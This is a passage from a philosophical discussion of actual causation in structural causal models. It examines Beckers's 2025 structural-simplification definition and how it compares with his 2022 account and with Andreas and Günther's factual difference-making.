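The researcher's best guess is the model that allows only the results seen so far, with no redundant arrows. She also considers versions with fewer arrows, which Beckers calls structural simplifications, but finds them less plausible the more arrows they lack. If she learns that Y counterfactually depended on X in some actual case, she can rule out every version in which X is not upstream of Y. Beckers proposes that a claim of actual causation is the weakest claim about dependence that could conflict with every version she still considers possible. On this definition, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if, given what actually happened, Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x in some structural simplification of the true model. "Depends" here means only that Y might have been different if X had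 been different.

### Removing the arrow from Billy's rock

When we remove an arrow from Z to Y, the new equation for Y allows every value that the old equation could have given for some value of Z. When we apply the definition to a deterministic model, we may remove an arrow only if

- Z no longer lies upstream of Y by any other path, and
- the actual values of the variables left in Y's equation still guarantee Y's actual value.

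In late preemption, these conditions allow us to remove two of the five arrows.

| Arrow | Can we remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ST to SH | No | Nothing else guarantees that Suzy's rock hits |
| BT to BH | Yes | Suzy's hit guarantees that Billy's rock misses |
| SH to BH | No | Billy's throw does not guarantee that his rock misses |
| SH to BS | No | Billy's miss does not guarantee that the bottle shatters |
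| BH to BS | Yes | Suzy's hit guarantees that the bottle shatters |

Suzy's throw is a cause because of what happens when we remove the arrow from BH to BS:

1. The old equation was BS = SH or BH. If SH = 1, it gives BS = 1 whatever BH is. If SH = 0, it gives 0 or 1, depending on BH.
2. The new equation is therefore BS = 1 if SH = 1, and BS ∈ {0, 1} if SH = 0.
3. Set ST to 0. Suzy's rock does not hit, so SH = 0.
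4. BS may now be 0, so the bottle might have survived if Suzy had not thrown.

Billy's throw is not a cause. In the full model, the bottle shatters whether or not he throws. Removing either or both of the removable arrows cuts every path from his throw to the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on his throw in any simplification.

This definition still relies on sufficiency. We can remove Billy's arrow only because Suzy's hit was enough to shatter the bottle, and the shattering depends on her throw only once the arrow is removed. The 2022 definition has similar steps. We first find conditions that guarantee the outcome, then check whether an alternative would lose the guarantee. This similarity helps explain why the two definitions usually agree despite such different motivations.

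The new motivation leaves part of the earlier problem unsolved. Someone who hears that Suzy's throw broke the bottle learns that her throwing affects the bottle. Billy's throwing affects it too, in the same general sense, so "Either child's throw can break the bottle" would tell a listener more about the model's structure than "Suzy's throw broke it". The purpose of communicating a model explains why true statements of actual causation are useful, but gives only a limited reason for having a concept that leaves Billy out.

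### Where the old and new definitions disagree

Now suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. Neither definition counts her not throwing as a cause. The 2022 definition excludes it because a throw would have guaranteed the shattering through her hit alone, so throwing can replace not throwing.

Beckers noticed in 2025 that adding one obvious detail changes the result of the old definition. Let SA be 1 if Suzy's aim is accurate, and let SH = ST ∧ SA. Her not throwing still guarantees that her rock doesn't hit, and together with Billy's throw it guarantees the shattering. But her throwing no longer guarantees that her rock hits, because her aim might be bad. Throwing therefore cannot replace not throwing, so under the old definition her *not* throwing becomes a cause of the shattering.

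The 2025 definition avoids this result. Her not throwing guarantees that her rock does not hit, so we can remove the arrow from SA to SH. Without that arrow, her rock might have hit or missed if she had thrown. The bottle would have shattered either way, from her rock if it hit or from Billy's if it missed.

The rule about other paths is essential here. Without it, we could also remove the arrow from SH to BS, because Billy's hit guarantees the shattering. Then, if Suzy had thrown and hit, Billy's rock would have missed and the bottle might have survived, so her not throwing would again be a cause. The rule prevents us from removing the arrow because SH still affects BS through BH.

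Beckers adds that his old definition faces the problem only if Suzy's accuracy is modeled as an ordinary variable, which he says is arguably not the best choice. He would rather use a nondeterministic equation, with SH ∈ {0, 1} if she throws and SH = 0 if she doesn't. That is a reasonable way to describe an unreliable thrower, but the old definition does not apply to such equations.

He reports that the two definitions agree on every example in his 2021 paper, but they seem to disagree on the example behind the parcel story. Posting the parcel and ticking the box guarantee that it goes by rail, so we can remove the clerk's influence on the route. If the box is blank, the parcel might then go by road or air, but it arrives either way. We cannot remove the influence of posting, because without it nothing guarantees that the parcel was sent. The arrival therefore does not depend on the ticked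 box in any simplification, so the tick is not a cause, which is another improvement.

The new definition shares some weaknesses of the old one. If the model of the office fire has a variable for whether flames are spreading, the sprinklers guarantee the building's survival by themselves, so we can remove the arrow from the flames to survival. Without the fire, the sprinklers would not have gone off, and under the simplified equation the building might have burned down, so the fire again counts as a cause of its survival.

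| Candidate cause and outcome | 2022 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Each gunman's shot, death | Cause | Cause |
| Suzy's not throwing, shattering (her accuracy is a variable) | Cause | Not a cause |
| Ticking the box, parcel's arrival | Cause | Not a cause |
| Fire, building's survival (spreading flames are a variable) | Cause | Cause |
| Flipping the switch, train's arrival (a variable for each track) | Cause | Cause |

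### A very broad "might"

Beckers remarks that one can take the 2025 definition to vindicate the much-criticised idea that "actual causation is counterfactual dependence after all". He adds that this requires interpreting possibility very broadly.

In the full model, Billy's rock would certainly have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. The bottle "might have survived" only in a model that omits the effect of his rock. Beckers's reason for considering such models is that we are uncertain which model is true, and he treats them as less plausible the more they omit. The most extreme one has no arrows at all, and the researcher can never quite rule it out. But someone who is sure of Billy's aim and knows that rocks break bottles has no such uncertainty, and will still say that Suzy broke the bottle.

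The 2025 definition keeps the form of the but-for test but changes what counts as possible. The Halpern-Pearl definitions also find a dependence by ignoring Billy's rock, but they fix its value, whereas Beckers leaves open what happens without Suzy's hit. He no longer claims to avoid dependence, and instead offers a reason for being interested in dependence under conditions that did not obtain.

### Factual, regular or counterfactual?

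Andreas and Günther make a stronger claim than Beckers does. *Factual Difference-Making* (Günther 2024) presents their approach as an alternative to counterfactual difference-making, one that does not face the problem of redundant causation, which includes preemption and overdetermination. Their definition leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred and then adds the cause, rather than supposing that the cause did not occur. They have also published regularity theories.

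Beckers proved in 2026 that, for their 2025 definition, the choice between these descriptions makes no difference to any verdict. Let C be the cause and E the effect. All three versions keep some of the actual facts and equations, and require that adding C to them guarantee E. They also share Andreas and Günther's conditions on downstream equations and deviant facts. They differ only in what the kept facts and equations must leave open:

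- In the factual version, they settle neither whether C occurred nor whether E did.
- In the regularity version, they do not guarantee E.
- In the counterfactual version, they do not guarantee E even when we suppose that C did not occur.

Each version also requires that we could not have kept any more of the facts without breaking its condition.

The factual and regularity versions are provably equivalent. C and E both occurred, and the kept facts and equations are all true of what happened, so they can't imply that C or E did not occur. They therefore leave both events unsettled as long as they guarantee neither. If they don't guarantee E, they don't guarantee C either, because adding C would guarantee E. Not guaranteeing E is therefore enough to leave both events unsettled. The same reasoning applies to any larger set of facts, so the two versions also set the same requirement on how many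 facts to keep.

For the counterfactual version, Beckers uses Ackermans's result that we can leave out the equation for C without changing any verdict. If the kept facts and equations guarantee E, they still do when we add that C did not occur. Conversely, suppose they guarantee E when we add that C did not occur. Every version also requires that they guarantee E when we add that C occurred. C either occurred or did not, so they guarantee E without either addition. The factual version is therefore also equivalent to the counterfactual one.

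In the case of the two gunmen, the factual version keeps only the equation D = G1 or G2. The counterfactual version can keep the same equation, because even if we suppose that the first gunman did not fire, the second may or may not have fired, so whether the victim died is still undetermined.

The counterfactual version is much weaker than the but-for test, since it requires only that the effect would no longer be guaranteed without the cause. Someone might therefore object to calling it counterfactual difference-making. Beckers replies with Andreas and Günther's own criteria. They say their regularity theory is not counterfactual because it does not involve considering what would have happened without the cause. The new version does involve this. They also take counterfactual accounts to be those on which dependence is sufficient for causation. The new version meets this criterion except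 for its condition about deviant facts, and Halpern's counterfactual definition has a similar exception when it includes a normality ordering.

Ackermans had already proved a related result in 2025 for his equivalent definition, which starts from a complete alternative situation without C or E. He considers this definition only partly counterfactual because it keeps the facts that the alternative situation shares with the actual one and leaves all other variables without values.

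He therefore also proposed a fully counterfactual version, in which those variables keep their values from the alternative situation unless adding C changes them. This version gives the same verdicts as Andreas and Günther's definition in all the cases they discuss, including preemption and omissions. Every cause under their definition is a cause under his, but he gives a model in which the reverse fails. In it, A, B, C and E all occur. If C occurs, E occurs exactly when A and B both occur or neither does. If C doesn't occur, E occurs when at least one of A and B does.

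In the only alternative situation without C and E, A and B are also absent. Adding C to that situation produces E, so C is a cause on the fully counterfactual version. Andreas and Günther's definition requires us to keep A or B, since we can keep either without settling C or E. If we keep A and add C, whether E occurs still depends on B, so C is not a cause. Ackermans had no clear intuition about such cases and found disagreements only where the equations were similarly complicated.

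Ackermans thought that leaving variables without values was unheard of in counterfactual theories. Beckers disagrees, because strong sufficiency also leaves variables without values. Andreas and Günther require the cause and the kept facts to guarantee the effect, which amounts to requiring strong sufficiency along a network made up of the variables whose equations they have kept. So the "factual" element in their definition is also the main element in Beckers's explanations. Having this element does not by itself determine whether an account is counterfactual.

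### Do equal verdicts make equal accounts?

Two definitions can cover the same cases for different reasons. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but equal sides and equal angles are different properties. Similarly, Andreas and Günther could accept the theorems and insist that C caused E because the factual condition holds, and that the counterfactual condition merely holds in the same cases. Beckers discusses this objection and finds a precedent for it in Lewis, who showed in 1973 that, given determinism and an extra assumption, the conditions of a regularity analysis imply counterfactual dependence. Lewis used this result to explain why regularity analyses work as well as they do, and did not conclude that they were the same as his own.

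Beckers accepts the general point but gives three replies. He first argues that Lewis's result was much weaker. It held in only one direction and needed further assumptions, and Lewis still rejected regularity theories. The versions Beckers compares agree in every model, and they use the same equations, facts, interventions and ranking of deviancy. This shows that they are unusually close, but it doesn't answer the objection by itself, since the two descriptions of a triangle also agree in every case.

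Beckers also replies that Andreas and Günther's arguments against counterfactual accounts rest on verdicts. When they compare a related analysis of theirs with counterfactual accounts, they conclude that their analysis "tallies better with our causal judgments". But a counterfactual account that gives all the same verdicts fits those judgments equally well. This is a convincing answer to the arguments they have made, though they could still look for others.

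Finally, he replies that anyone who thinks one version is more basic should say what the difference is and why it matters for judging accounts of causation. He finds no such explanation in their work beyond the verdicts. If their 2024 attempt to derive a model's equations from particular facts succeeded, it would give them a reason to regard regularities as basic. But that reason would come from their interpretation of the equations, which one could combine with any of the three versions.

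The same demand applies to Beckers, who has given three different grounds for definitions with nearly the same verdicts, and he meets part of it. The 2022 paper explains why an agent would want to know which variables to leave alone, and the 2025 paper explains what a listener can learn about a model from a statement of dependence. Neither explanation follows from the verdicts. But they explain different things, and a reader who accepts both still has to decide whether actual causes matter because they guide action or because they carry information about structure.
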